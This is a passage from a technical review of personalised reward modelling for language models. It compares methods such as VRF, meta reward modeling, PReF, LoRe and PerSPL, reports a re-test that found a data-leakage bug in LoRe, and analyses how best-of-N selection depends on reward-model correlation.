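Kim and Kim's remedy has three parts. During training, they pair every user with an artificial opposite and penalise the encoder unless their means point in opposite directions and their spreads match. They then pass z through a series of learned transformations, called a flow, so the distribution over users can take more complicated shapes than a bell curve. Finally, they let the decoder adjust how strongly z affects the score. The flow seems to matter most. With four types and the larger model, versions without it stayed at about 57% accuracy, the flow alone reached 59.1%, and the flow with either of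 the other parts reached about 62%.

The gain over a single score fell from 4.5 points to 1.2 when users supplied only two to four choices. The test users were new, but the training data contained users of all four types, so the encoder only had to identify each new user's type.

### Keeping track of uncertainty

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* presents variational reward factorization (VRF), which combines an encoder like VPL's with shared scoring functions and keeps a measure of uncertainty for each user.

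The encoder turns each choice into a bell curve, and VRF combines the curves by giving more weight to the narrower ones. Suppose the curve from one choice is centered at position 1 with a variance of 0.25, and the curve from another is centered at −1 with a variance of 1. The first gets four times the weight, so the combined curve is centered at (4 × 1 + 1 × (−1)) / 5 = 0.6, with a variance of 1/5 = 0.2.

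The combined variance would also be 1/5 if both choices had suggested the same position. Conflict between choices therefore doesn't increase the combined variance unless the encoder has already given those choices wider curves, which it may learn to do. In one comparison of two PRISM users with ten choices each, the user with more varied preferences got the more uncertain estimate.

Each scoring function also has a position and a spread in the same space. VRF measures the distance from the user to each function and converts the distances into weights that are positive and add up to 1, with the nearest function getting the most. A new user therefore needs only one pass through the encoder, without any fitting. This takes 0.6 milliseconds, against 83 to 114 for the methods that fit weights step by step. (Both figures leave out the time the language model needs to read the choices.)

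To discount uncertain predictions, VRF looks at how much the scoring functions disagree about a pair. Let m be the weighted average of the score differences and v their weighted variance. The predicted probability is

σ(m / √(1 + πv/8))

Suppose a user has equal weights on two functions. One scores the first response 3 points higher than the second, and the other scores it 1 point lower. Then m is 1 and v is 4, so the probability that the user prefers the first response is 65%, compared with 73% without the discount. During training, the discount also reduces the influence of pairs on which the functions disagree like this.

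This is an imperfect measure of uncertainty about the user. Someone who cares equally about two qualities gets the same discount as someone whose weights the model can't determine. The discount also never changes the sign of m, so it can't change which response ranks first, and any effect on accuracy has to come from training.

The team trained VRF and a single-score model from the same small language model, with 0.6 billion parameters. The table shows accuracy on unseen users:

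| Test | Choices from each new user | Single score | VRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most varied users | 9 | 90.5 ± 0.4% | 95.1 ± 0.3% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 50 | 60.4 ± 0.6% | 62.4 ± 1.1% |
| PRISM | about 10 | 60.2 ± 0.9% | 61.6 ± 0.5% |

The gain was largest for the simulated users, which are weighted sums of reward models. For real people it was two points or less. On PRISM, the gain also depended on the training method. Replacing the discounted loss with the ordinary one lowered accuracy to 58.1%, below the single-score model's. When the team fine-tuned only a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network, VRF reached 60.6%.

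The predicted probabilities improved more clearly than the rankings. On PRISM, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 8.4 percentage points to 2.7, which helps developers judge when to rely on a prediction. The gap didn't shrink in the Reddit test shown in the table.

### Training the starting point

If a developer fits weights with a few gradient steps, the result depends heavily on the starting weights. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains those starting weights. Its method, meta reward modeling, adapts a 2017 technique for training models that learn quickly.

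Training simulates new users. For each seen user, the algorithm begins at the shared starting weights, takes one gradient step on a tenth of that user's choices, and computes the loss on the other nine tenths. It then adjusts the starting weights and the shared scoring functions to reduce this loss. This favors starting weights from which a single step greatly improves predictions for a user.

Suppose every user is like either Ana or Ben, and the starting weights are (1, −0.5), halfway between theirs. The model then predicts a 50% chance that a new user picks the long answer over the short one. With a step size of 0.5, one step moves the weights to (1.25, 0) if the user picks the long answer and to (0.75, −1) if the user picks the short one. Either way, the new weights are close to those of the person more likely to make that choice.

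Cai and colleagues also give users who are hard to fit more influence over training. They multiply each user's loss L by σ((L − t)/0.5), where t is a threshold based on the losses of the users in the same training step. The multiplier is 0.88 for a user whose loss is 1 above the threshold and 0.12 for one whose loss is 1 below it. In the main experiments each step included only two users, so a user counted as hard to fit mainly by having a higher loss than the other user.

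The researchers used the internal states of an existing Skywork reward model and only two scoring functions. They repeated each test with 20 different divisions into seen and unseen users:

| Test | Choices from each new user | Single score | Meta reward modeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Those from about three conversations | 64.2 ± 0.6% | 64.9 ± 0.4% |
| Reddit TL;DR, 100 per seen user | 50 | 67.8 ± 0.8% | 69.0 ± 0.8% |
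| Reddit TL;DR, 150 per seen user | 50 | 68.2 ± 0.8% | 69.5 ± 0.8% |

The method's accuracy on PRISM rose to 65.2% with a newer Skywork model, but most of the baselines used the older one, so the comparison in the table is fairer.

The 0.7-point margin on PRISM understates the benefit of training the starting point. When the researchers fitted each user's weights without that training, accuracy was 63.1%, about a point worse than not personalising at all. Giving hard-to-fit users extra influence added only 0.4 points.

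The choice of underlying model may matter more than personalisation. On PRISM, the single-score model built on Skywork scored 64.2%, while VRF, built on a much smaller general language model, scored 61.6%. The two teams prepared the data differently, so the comparison is rough, but the 2.6-point difference is larger than the gain from personalisation in either study.

Cai and colleagues also report accuracy for the tenth of unseen PRISM users whom the model predicted worst. It was 37.9%, well below chance, and 37.2% when hard-to-fit users had no extra influence in training. Accuracy this low could be due to luck rather than very unusual tastes, because each user had only about nine test pairs in VRF's version of PRISM. If a model had a 65% chance of getting each pair right for every user, the worst tenth would still average about 37%. The same noise affects training, where some users will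 seem hard to fit only because a few of their choices went against the model's predictions.

### Asking better questions

The methods so far take a user's choices as given. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) introduced PReF, which also selects which comparisons to show the user.

It fits the user's weights by logistic regression, with a penalty proportional to the sum of their squares. The penalty ensures a single best set of weights, but it does so by favouring small ones. In Cleo's case, it would favour Ana's weights over Ben's because 1² + 0² is less than 1² + (−1)². This is no evidence that Cleo resembles Ana, so the method still needs a good question.

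PReF looks for the pair of responses whose outcome is most uncertain given the choices so far. Let d be the list of differences between the two responses in a past comparison, one for each scoring function, and q the predicted probability of the user's choice. The method computes

H = βI + the sum over past choices of q(1 − q) · ddᵀ

where I is the identity matrix and β sets the strength of the penalty. H records how much the past choices have revealed about each combination of functions. The uncertainty about a new pair with differences d is then proportional to √(dᵀH⁻¹d).

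For Cleo, we can take (1, −0.5) as the current estimate and set β to 0.1. The uncertainty is then 1.01 for a pair that differs by 1 only in correctness and 1.63 for a pair that differs by 1 only in verbosity. PReF would therefore favour asking about verbosity, which her first three choices did not settle.

The method can generate its own questions rather than use a fixed list. It calculates which combination of functions is most uncertain, then uses a language model to write one response that scores high on that combination and one that scores low. This works only if the language model can produce such a pair. The method also treats all combinations alike, so some questions may test qualities that rarely differ between the answers this user will see.

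With simulated users, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. Shenfeld and colleagues also compared PReF with a single-score model, using AUROC to measure how well each one separated preferred from rejected responses. With fewer than ten answers from each new user, PReF scored 10% to 15% higher.

PReF's reported gains in prediction, including the reduction in questions, all come from simulated choices. In one of the two datasets, a language model simulated 84 users, each with two traits, such as preferring concise answers. The other was PRISM with machine-made choices added, because PReF starts training from a table of users and response pairs and needs many users to have judged the same pairs, which PRISM's participants hadn't. A separate study with volunteers tested the responses that PReF helped produce, not its predictions.

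### Tastes outside the shared range

All of these methods assume that a new user's taste lies within the range that the shared functions, types or vectors already cover. Suppose Dev likes long answers for their own sake and has weights (1, 1). If two responses are equally correct and one is longer by 1, he picks the longer one 73% of the time, while Ana picks it 50% of the time and Ben 27%. A mixture of Anas and Bens can only predict a probability between 27% and 50%, however many choices Dev makes. VRF, LoRe and PAL all have this kind of limit.

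PReF and meta reward modeling don't restrict the weights in this way, so they could represent Dev. But if he also loves jokes and none of the functions measures humour, they may attribute his choices to another feature that the funny responses shared. If the funny responses he picked were also informal, for example, the model may give informality too much weight, and it will then score informal answers too highly when they aren't funny.

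The tests on PRISM and Reddit TL;DR could hardly reveal this problem, because the seen and unseen users again came from one pool. VRF's seen and unseen PRISM users were spread over its scoring functions in similar proportions. The VRF paper presents this as a sign that the functions generalise, but two groups from the same pool should look similar anyway. PReF's 84 simulated users drew their traits from the same seven pairs of opposites. Cai and colleagues add that their method assumes tastes don't change over time. If tastes do change, a user who was once inside the range may leave it.

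In VRF, every additional choice reduces the variance of the user's estimated position, even if no position in the space describes that user well, so the variance is not a reliable sign of how well the model fits the user. A developer could hold back some of the user's choices and check the predictions against them, but if the user has made only ten choices, few can be held back.

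## What happened when the methods were re-tested

A re-test undercut LoRe's evidence that user weights could work for real people. In April 2025, Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe predicted 71.0% of the choices of PRISM participants it had not trained on, using about four choices from each. A pooled Bradley–Terry model predicted 61.0%. In November 2026, Eldagla and colleagues re-tested LoRe with its team's released code and found that the data-preparation script leaked the correct answers. After they fixed it, LoRe did no better than an off-the-shelf reward model.

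### Brackets around the rejected reply

The script stored the reply a user chose as plain text but the rejected replies as a list. When the program turned that list into text for the reward model, it left in the list's punctuation. The reply "Talk to your manager" would reach the model with a square bracket and a quotation mark at each end if the user rejected it, but without them if the user chose it.

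A model can detect that punctuation without learning anything about what people like. The held-out pairs went through the same script, so this worked on them too, and accuracy was about 98%. The error also made the separate scoring functions pointless. They all learned to detect the same brackets, so changing their weights for each user still gave every user the same ranking.

Eldagla and colleagues formatted both replies as plain text. They also dropped the 151 conversation turns, out of 12,999, that had no rejected reply. The script had given the model an empty pair of brackets in place of each missing reply. Accuracy fell to about 59%, matching that of the Skywork reward model that supplied LoRe's features.

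They corrected a second mistake. LoRe has an optional penalty that keeps its scoring functions close to Skywork's last-layer weights. The released code loaded Skywork without its last layer, then used a column from a matrix deeper in the network as those weights. Any baseline computed from that column would not be Skywork's real accuracy.

These are the main results for unseen users in the original LoRe paper:

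| Test | Off-the-shelf model | Pooled Bradley–Terry | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most varied users | 76.1% | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| PersonalLLM, least varied users | 83.7% | 93.1% | 96.1% |
| Reddit TL;DR, 100 choices per seen user | 57.3% | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| Reddit TL;DR, 150 choices per seen user | 57.3% | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| PRISM | 57.3% | 61.0% | 71.0% |

The formatting error doesn't fully explain the published PRISM figure, which is 71.0% rather than 98%. One scoring function is enough to detect brackets, so a pooled model trained on the same text should also have reached about 98%, but its published score is 61.0%. Either the published results came from a different version of the script, or the methods received differently formatted data. Eldagla and colleagues report that LoRe's developers, in private correspondence, attributed the discrepancy to the preprocessing bug. This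 account is second-hand and leaves unclear which published numbers the bug affected. The faulty run that Eldagla and colleagues had to repeat was on PRISM, so the error gives less reason to doubt the PersonalLLM and TL;DR results.

An earlier warning came in January 2026, when Cai and colleagues ran LoRe on PRISM and got 63.1% for unseen users, about a point below their pooled model's 64.2%. They used LoRe's datasets and its way of dividing users. Xu and colleagues ran LoRe's released code on other datasets in October 2026. Neither team documents using the faulty script, and their results suggest they didn't, because the script would have made their pooled models score far higher.

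### Splitting the weights into two parts

Eldagla and colleagues also proposed a method of their own, reward basis decomposition, which writes each user's weights as a sum:

w_u = w̄ + d_u

The shared part, w̄, is the same for everyone, and the personal part, d_u, is the difference between user u's weights and w̄. If the only users were Ana, with weights (1, 0), and Ben, with weights (1, −1), the shared part would be (1, −0.5), and their personal parts would be (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5). Setting the personal parts to zero after training shows how much they contribute. They matter a great deal for Ana and Ben, because the shared part alone gives the long and short answers equal scores.

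The same scores can be split into shared and personal parts in many ways, because adding an amount to everyone's personal part and subtracting it from the shared part changes no score. To settle on one split, the researchers penalised large values in both parts. In the version they chose, the penalty on the personal part was a thousand times heavier, so whatever users have in common ends up in the shared part.

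They tested the method on 200 English-speaking Community Alignment users with a median of 225 choices each, using between one and 20 scoring functions. With five or more functions, the results were:

| Model | Accuracy on training pairs | Accuracy on held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, off the shelf | – | 64% |
| LoRe, corrected | 99.5% | 61% |
| Shared and personal parts | 72.5% | 67% |

LoRe memorised its training pairs and did worse than the model it started from. The new method gained three points, and the researchers attribute the difference to its penalties rather than to a more expressive model. They tuned those penalties on separate validation data and ran LoRe without its own penalty, the setting most favourable to LoRe. LoRe nearly matched Skywork when it used a single function, which prevents it from distinguishing between users.

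None of the new method's six-point lead over LoRe came from personalisation. Setting every personal part to zero changed accuracy by 0.07 percentage points, well within the variation between runs.

The heavy penalty could have suppressed real differences between users, so the researchers repeated the fit with nine penalty strengths, including zero. The personal part didn't help at any strength. It also didn't help the 141 users with at least 200 choices each, or the 37 with at least 250. In another check, they predicted each user's choices with the rule fitted to a different, randomly chosen user. The other person's rule worked about as well as the user's own on both Community Alignment and PRISM.

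For new users, the team trained on 140 people and tested on the other 60. The shared part alone was 66.6% accurate for these unseen users, against 63.8% for Skywork. They then kept everything else fixed and fitted a personal part to each new user's choices:

| Choices from each new user | Accuracy with a personal part | Change from the shared part alone |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 points |
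| 10 | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 points |
| 25 | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 points |
| 50 | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 points |

The margins are standard deviations over three runs, so the individual losses are uncertain, but none of the four budgets produced a gain. A company with customers like these would do better to use the shared rule for everyone.

It is hard to describe what that rule rewards. The researchers compared it with directions in the network's internal state that stand for named qualities, and found weak matches with confidence, fluency, helpfulness and formatting. The rule doesn't just reward length, since always choosing the reply with more words would be right only 50.8% of the time. The named qualities are much less certain than the three-point gain, because each direction was made from contrasting examples written by a language model, and the choice of model mattered. For repetition, two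 models' examples produced directions that pointed partly opposite ways.

### Could the method have found personal tastes?

A method that finds no personal tastes may be bad at detecting them. On their 60 simulated users, Eldagla and colleagues found that a user's own rule beat another user's by 40 points on average, so the method works when users disagree strongly and in ways that fit its assumptions.

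They then planted artificial preferences in PRISM. They picked a direction in the reward model's internal state, removed users' existing preferences along it, and split the users into two groups with opposite preferences. The model's internal states for the replies came from the real data, and each user supplied 15 pairs. With a randomly chosen direction, accuracy was 54% without the planted preference and 83% with it. Rules fitted to individual users reached 88%, while a single rule for all users reached 57%. Directions for confidence and fluency gave nearly the same results.

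This shows that 15 choices can be enough, but the planted preference was very strong. Its size was half the typical length of the difference between two replies' internal states. If those differences were spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, a typical difference along any one direction would be 1/64 of that length, and the planted preference would be 32 times as large as that difference. The only other strength the team reported was eight times greater, so the experiment doesn't show how weak a preference can be before the method fails to detect it. Real users are also unlikely to fall into two exactly opposed groups.

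The researchers accept that their method may have missed some tastes. They used one frozen reward model with 8 billion parameters and allowed only weighted sums of its features, so retraining the whole network might reveal more.

Checks like these are also affordable. The whole project, including discarded runs, cost less than $15 in rented GPU time, because the team stored the features once and did the fitting on CPUs.

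### A comparison where personalised models won

Xu and colleagues reached a more favourable result a month earlier. Their comparison included several methods from the previous sections and GPO (group preference optimisation), which uses a transformer to predict a user's next choice from earlier ones. These are the accuracies for unseen users, as means and standard deviations over five runs:

| Method | PersonalLLM | HelpSteer2 | Reddit TL;DR | Chatbot Arena |
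|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled Bradley–Terry | 89.0 ± 3.8 | 63.2 ± 3.8 | 64.3 ± 3.8 | 78.1 ± 3.0 |
| VPL | 89.8 ± 1.2 | 59.6 ± 0.6 | 56.9 ± 1.3 | 61.9 ± 6.3 |
| PAL | 85.2 ± 1.5 | 56.9 ± 1.0 | 56.4 ± 1.2 | 58.4 ± 3.0 |
| GPO | 89.6 ± 6.8 | 66.4 ± 2.3 | 64.6 ± 2.7 | 77.7 ± 1.4 |
| LoRe | 94.0 ± 0.9 | 70.1 ± 1.0 | 68.4 ± 0.4 | 78.4 ± 2.1 |
| Meta reward modeling | 92.0 ± 0.5 | 70.9 ± 0.4 | 69.8 ± 0.6 | 77.2 ± 1.6 |
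| PerSPL | 95.5 ± 0.2 | 71.2 ± 0.8 | 70.1 ± 0.6 | 81.0 ± 2.4 |

New users supplied 9 choices in PersonalLLM, 10 in HelpSteer2, 50 in TL;DR and 12 in Chatbot Arena. LoRe beat the pooled model by about four points on TL;DR, but by only 0.3 points on Chatbot Arena, which is less than one vote out of the roughly 285 used for testing on new users.

VPL and PAL did far worse than the pooled model on both datasets of real people's choices. This is poor evidence against the methods, because they ran on GPT-2 and OPT-350M, the small, old language models in their released code, while the others used Skywork's features. When Cai and colleagues gave most methods the same Skywork features, VPL scored 67.7% on TL;DR and PAL scored 65.9%. Both scores are around ten points higher than in the table, but still no better than the 67.8% that Cai and colleagues' pooled model scored.

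PerSPL, the method that Xu and colleagues propose, has the same form as LoRe but also learns from responses that nobody has rated. It works in four steps:

1. It trains on the users' choices with a small added penalty, the square of the average of the two scores in each pair. The penalty pulls a pair of scores such as 101 and 100 towards 0.5 and −0.5, which makes scores for different prompts roughly comparable.
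2. For each user, it fits a rising curve that turns a score into the probability that the response was one the user chose rather than rejected.
3. It scores a large pool of single responses. On TL;DR, it labels a response as liked by that user if the curve gives more than 80%, labels it as disliked if the curve gives less than 20%, and leaves out the rest.
4. It trains a new model on the real choices and these guessed labels together, then repeats the process.

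The guessed labels come from the model's own predictions, so they can reinforce its mistakes as well as its successes. Without the penalty in the first step, they lowered accuracy for seen users by 2.9 to 6.5 points in four tests on HelpSteer2 and TL;DR. With the penalty, they raised it by 0.5 to 1.8 points. The gains for unseen users were smaller, at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.0 points, and only the 0.6-point gain was clearly distinguishable from zero.

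So most of PerSPL's lead over LoRe on those datasets must have another source. Xu and colleagues also tested a version without the penalty or the unrated responses, which left a model of the same form as LoRe, trained on the same choices:

| Test, unseen users | LoRe | PerSPL, real choices only | Full PerSPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 70.1% | 71.1% | 71.2% |
| Reddit TL;DR, 100 choices per seen user | 68.4% | 69.7% | 70.1% |
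| Reddit TL;DR, 150 choices per seen user | 67.7% | 69.6% | 70.3% |

In each row, the stripped-down version accounts for more than two thirds of the lead, so training details such as the learning rate made more difference than the new idea. On the harder version of HelpSteer2, where most simulated users care about a single quality, LoRe and full PerSPL were practically tied.

The lead on Chatbot Arena is larger, at 2.7 points over LoRe, but that is only about eight votes. The researchers give a 95% interval of 1.1 to 4.3 points, which covers variation between five runs with the same 38 people but not how much the gain would vary with different people. They didn't test the stripped-down version on Chatbot Arena, so it's unclear whether the unrated responses are responsible for the gain.

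The source of the unrated responses also matters. In a PersonalLLM test with a fifth of the labels deliberately flipped, PerSPL raised accuracy for unseen users from 82.7% to 84.8% when the unrated responses came from the same chatbots as the rated ones. When they all came from two other chatbots, accuracy was 82.5%, no better than without them.

### Personalising from a description of the user

Ma and colleagues also trained personalised models on Chatbot Arena choices and tested them on Personalized RewardBench. That benchmark has one question per user and no earlier choices, so no method could fit weights to a new user. The team adapted PAL to predict a user's weights from a profile and VPL to read a description instead of past choices. They also tested SynthesizeMe, which normally writes a persona from a user's choices and uses it to guide the judgment.

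For each method, they trained a version with and without an extra summary of the user. In training, a language model wrote this summary from the user's earlier questions. The table gives the average accuracy over the three subjects:

| Method | Llama 3B, no summary | Llama 3B, summary | Llama 8B, no summary | Llama 8B, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 70.4% | 68.5% | 59.2% | 61.1% |
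| SynthesizeMe | 69.3% | 67.1% | 60.2% | 59.9% |
| GPO | 64.0% | 66.1% | 64.3% | 65.3% |
| VPL | 54.9% | 56.3% | 64.2% | 66.6% |
| PAL | 58.6% | 52.7% | 49.9% | 55.3% |

On the smaller Llama, the plain Bradley–Terry model beat every personalised method. On the larger one, GPO and VPL beat it by about five points, but only because the Bradley–Terry model did so badly there. The small Bradley–Terry model without a summary still has the best result in the table. Its advantage may not come from a complete lack of user information, since the paper's description of the training indicates that it received some profile text even without a summary.

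Ma and colleagues had more success when they trained a separate language model to infer a list of likely requirements from the user's history. Existing reward models usually did at least as well with this list as without any user information, whereas the raw history made them worse. A large part of the problem seems to be turning a history into something relevant to the current question, which none of the methods in the table were designed to do.

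### Why the results conflict

Three teams have compared LoRe with a pooled model on real people's choices and reported accuracy for unseen users. In the TL;DR rows below, each seen user supplied 100 choices.

| Test | Tested by | Pooled model | LoRe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Bose and colleagues | 61.0% | 71.0% | +10.0 |
| PRISM | Cai and colleagues | 64.2% | 63.1% | −1.1 |
| Reddit TL;DR | Bose and colleagues | 60.0% | 66.2% | +6.2 |
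| Reddit TL;DR | Xu and colleagues | 64.3% | 68.4% | +4.1 |
| Reddit TL;DR | Cai and colleagues | 67.8% | 68.6% | +0.8 |
| Chatbot Arena | Xu and colleagues | 78.1% | 78.4% | +0.3 |

On TL;DR, LoRe's accuracy varied by 2.4 points between teams, while the pooled model's varied by 7.8. LoRe's advantage shrank from six points to less than one as the pooled model's accuracy rose.

Xu's and Cai's teams both got 62.6% when they tested the same unmodified Skywork model on TL;DR. The difference between their pooled models must therefore come from the newly trained scorer, not the data. The scorer's accuracy varied more between runs for Xu's team (a standard deviation of 3.8 points) than for Cai's (0.8), which suggests that Xu's version was harder to train reliably. Bose and colleagues reported just 57.3% for what seems to be the same Skywork model. Reading the wrong weights could have caused this,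 but nobody has established that it did.

Other methods show the same pattern on PRISM. For unseen users, VPL scored 58.2% in the LoRe paper and 64.0% in the later test, while PAL rose from 59.0% to 61.4%. Of the existing personalised methods that Cai and colleagues re-ran on PRISM, only a fine-tuned version of SynthesizeMe beat the pooled model, by 0.3 points. Weak baselines are thus the best-documented reason some papers report large gains.

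The number of choices per user seems to matter less than whether they follow a pattern the model can represent. Too few choices are a plausible reason why others find no gain from personal weights, since PRISM participants had only 5.7 conversations each on average, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*. But Community Alignment users supplied more choices than the seen TL;DR users in these tests, and their personal weights still didn't help. For simulated HelpSteer2 users, ten choices were enough for a gain, and raising the number from 10 to 50 improved PerSPL's overall accuracy by only half a point.

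Noise makes a small number of choices less useful. If someone follows their own taste in 65% of choices, there is about a 9% chance that most of their first ten choices go against it, but with 250 choices this almost never happens. The shared part averages over everyone, so noise affects it much less. Noise could therefore explain the losses with five or ten choices, but it is a weaker explanation for the losses among the 37 people with at least 250.

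Xu and colleagues tested the effect of noise by flipping some of the simulated users' labels. PerSPL's lead over meta reward modeling grew from 0.8 points with no labels flipped to 6.7 points with half flipped. Flipping half the labels makes them random, so no method can learn preferences from them, and the 6.7-point lead must come from chance or some other difference between the models. The experiment is therefore of little use for judging how well the methods handle inconsistent people.

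The results also depend on whether the users are simulated or real. Simulated users differ in stable ways that a weighted sum can represent, and in the comparison by Xu and colleagues, LoRe beat the pooled model by 5.0 points on PersonalLLM and 6.9 on HelpSteer2. Some of the HelpSteer2 gain is again due to a weak baseline. Unmodified Skywork scored 67.4% there, so LoRe beat the better single-score model by only 2.7 points.

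TL;DR doesn't fit this explanation easily. Its raters had learned to apply a common standard, so personal taste should have mattered little, yet most of the personalised methods built on Skywork's features did better than the pooled model on this dataset. The raters may have applied the standard in consistently different ways, for example by caring more or less about missing details. Against the stronger baseline from Cai and colleagues, however, the personalised methods' advantage is only about a point.

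Nobody has yet tested a model on TL;DR with its personal part switched off, as Eldagla and colleagues did on Community Alignment. The closest evidence comes from Cai and colleagues, who varied the number of scoring functions in their method. With one function, nearly everyone gets the same ranking. Using two improved accuracy slightly, and adding more made no noticeable difference.

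## Whether better prediction yields responses people prefer

Companies usually use a reward model to pick the highest-scoring of many responses or to train a chatbot to write high-scoring ones, rather than to rank one random pair. Both uses favour responses that the model scores too highly, so a model with better pairwise accuracy can lead to worse responses.

Suppose 2% of a chatbot's responses contain a confident falsehood. These are its worst responses, but the reward model scores them above all others. The model ranks every other pair correctly. A random pair has a 4% chance of including a false response, so pairwise accuracy is 96%. Best-of-N, however, selects a false response whenever the candidates include one:

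| Candidates | Chance of selecting a false response |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 40 | 55% |
| 100 | 87% |

Reinforcement learning makes false responses more common when the reward model scores them above the rest. If they score 5 points higher and β is 1, the ideal solution multiplies their odds by about 148, which raises their share from 2% to 75%.

An inaccurate model can also select good responses. For example, a model that always gives the best of ten candidates the top score but orders the other nine at random will select the best response every time. Its accuracy is only about 60%, because it gets the nine pairs that include the best response right, along with about half of the other 36.

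### Thirty candidates in a user's own style

*Test-Time Personalization* (Zhang and He, 2026) tested best-of-N for users who want text that resembles their own writing. The five tasks were writing news headlines, scholarly paper titles, abstracts, product reviews and posts on a given topic. Each task used the 20 or 30 users with the longest histories. A 4-billion-parameter language model read examples of a user's earlier writing and produced 30 candidates for each new prompt.

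The researchers measured quality with ROUGE, which counts the words and word sequences that a candidate shares with the text the user wrote. They trained reward models on 80% of each user's data to predict ROUGE scores and tested them on the rest, so the test used new prompts from users already seen in training.

Perfect selection, which always picks the candidate with the highest ROUGE score, shows how much best-of-N could achieve. If candidates have an average score of μ and their scores spread out no more widely than a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the expected score of the best one is at most

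μ + σ√(2 ln N)

The proof uses the fact that e raised to the largest of N numbers can't exceed the sum of e raised to each of them. The expected gain is therefore at most ln N/λ + λσ²/2 for any positive λ. This bound is smallest when λ is √(2 ln N)/σ.

The gain grows very slowly with the number of candidates. Doubling the maximum gain from five candidates would take 625 candidates (5⁴). On headlines, perfect selection raised ROUGE from 0.129 with one candidate to 0.181 with five and 0.230 with 30. On titles and product reviews, perfect selection needed only about five to ten candidates to beat a language model fine-tuned on each user's writing.

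Learned reward models did much worse. On titles, a pooled model trained on everyone's data selected no better than chance. On product reviews, a separate reward model for each user gave worse results than the pooled model, even though the separate models' scores correlated slightly more strongly with ROUGE on average (0.43 against 0.40).

### Why the models failed

Zhang and He explain these failures through the correlation ρ between predicted and actual scores. If the two are linearly related, a candidate whose predicted score is two standard deviations above average will have an actual score about 2ρ standard deviations above average. Selecting responses with a reward model should then achieve a fraction ρ of the gain from perfect selection.

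An average correlation can hide two problems. For some users, the model gives nearly every candidate the same score. The researchers call this collapse and count users with a correlation below 0.1. For some prompts, the correlation is negative, so the model tends to select worse candidates. They call this reward hacking, although nothing in the experiment trains the language model to exploit the reward model. Their formula for the average score after selection combines both problems:

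μ + (1 − α) · [(1 − β)ρ₊ − β|ρ₋|] · σc√(ln N)

Here α is the share of users with collapsed models, and β is now the share of prompts with a negative correlation. The average correlation is ρ₊ for the other prompts and ρ₋ for those with a negative one. The constant c is fitted to the perfect-selection curve along with σ. Multiplying the first two factors after μ gives an effective correlation, which is the predicted fraction of the perfect-selection gain:

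| Task and reward model | α | β | ρ₊ | ρ₋ | Effective correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titles, pooled | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.300 | −0.261 | 0.035 |
| Titles, separate for each user | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.312 | −0.266 | 0.090 |
| Reviews, pooled | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.486 | −0.122 | 0.462 |
| Reviews, separate for each user | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.324 | −0.254 | 0.162 |

On titles, the pooled model's good and bad rankings nearly cancelled out. On reviews, the separate models collapsed for a quarter of the users (five people). Collapse was generally more common among users whose candidates all had similar ROUGE scores, because a model can fit such data fairly well by always predicting the average.

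The term "reward hacking" may exaggerate what happened on titles. A model that scored candidates at random would also have a negative correlation on about half of all prompts, so the 46% rate mostly indicates a lack of useful information. The evidence of harmful selection is clearer on headlines, where the pooled model lowered ROUGE from 0.376 to 0.316 with a different prompt for the language model.

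The formula's predictions differed from the observed ROUGE scores by 2.9% on average, but for the pooled model they differed by 8.8% on headlines and 7.4% on titles. The error on titles is large given that even perfect selection improved ROUGE there by only 18% and 25% in two further experiments. The researchers also measured the correlations on the same prompts they used to test selection, so the formula is better at explaining these results than at predicting new ones.

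### Giving unpredictable examples less influence

The proposed remedy adds a second output to each user's reward model. Besides a score m, the model predicts a variance s², and the loss for an actual score a is

½ ln s² + (a − m)² / (2s²)

The second term pulls m toward a with a force of (a − m)/s². Doubling the predicted standard deviation cuts that force to a quarter, so examples the model can't predict have less influence. The first term discourages the model from predicting a large variance for everything. The researchers also added a margin loss, which penalises the model unless each high-quality candidate scores clearly above the worse ones.

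This resembles the bell-curve version of distributional preference learning, but here the variance is used only during training. Zhang and He rank candidate responses by m alone. They tried subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from m, but it didn't help. Subtracting two standard deviations lowered ROUGE on headlines from 0.179 to 0.169.

The remedy eliminated collapse on all five tasks and reduced the average share of prompts with a negative correlation from 25% to 6%. The table gives ROUGE with 30 candidates when the language model's prompt included both examples of the user's writing and a description of their style:

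| Task | Random | Pooled | Separate | Separate, with remedy | Perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | 0.376 | 0.316 | 0.460 | 0.531 | 0.594 |
| Titles | 0.584 | 0.563 | 0.600 | 0.647 | 0.689 |
| Abstracts | 0.406 | 0.411 | 0.418 | 0.441 | 0.456 |
| Reviews | 0.259 | 0.263 | 0.278 | 0.337 | 0.352 |
| Posts | 0.245 | 0.242 | 0.262 | 0.286 | 0.303 |

The improved models achieved between 60% and 84% of the possible gain. In this experiment, the ordinary separate models beat the pooled one on reviews, so their failure in the main experiment depended partly on which candidates they chose from.

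A comparison of training losses on headlines shows how little an overall correlation can reveal about selection:

| Training loss | Correlation with ROUGE | Gain over random selection |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.790 | 8% |
| Squared error and margin | 0.790 | 8% |
| Predicted variance | 0.916 | 21% |
| Predicted variance and margin | 0.916 | 39% |

Adding the margin loss to the version with a predicted variance nearly doubled the gain without changing the correlation. The extra loss improves the ranking near the top, where best-of-N selects. The high correlation of 0.790 in the first row may come largely from distinguishing prompts that are easy to match from those that are hard, which doesn't help to choose between candidates for one prompt. The exact gains are less certain. Another comparison in the paper gives the last version in the table the same ROUGE score, 0.179, but puts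 random selection at 0.155, which would reduce the 39% gain to 15%.

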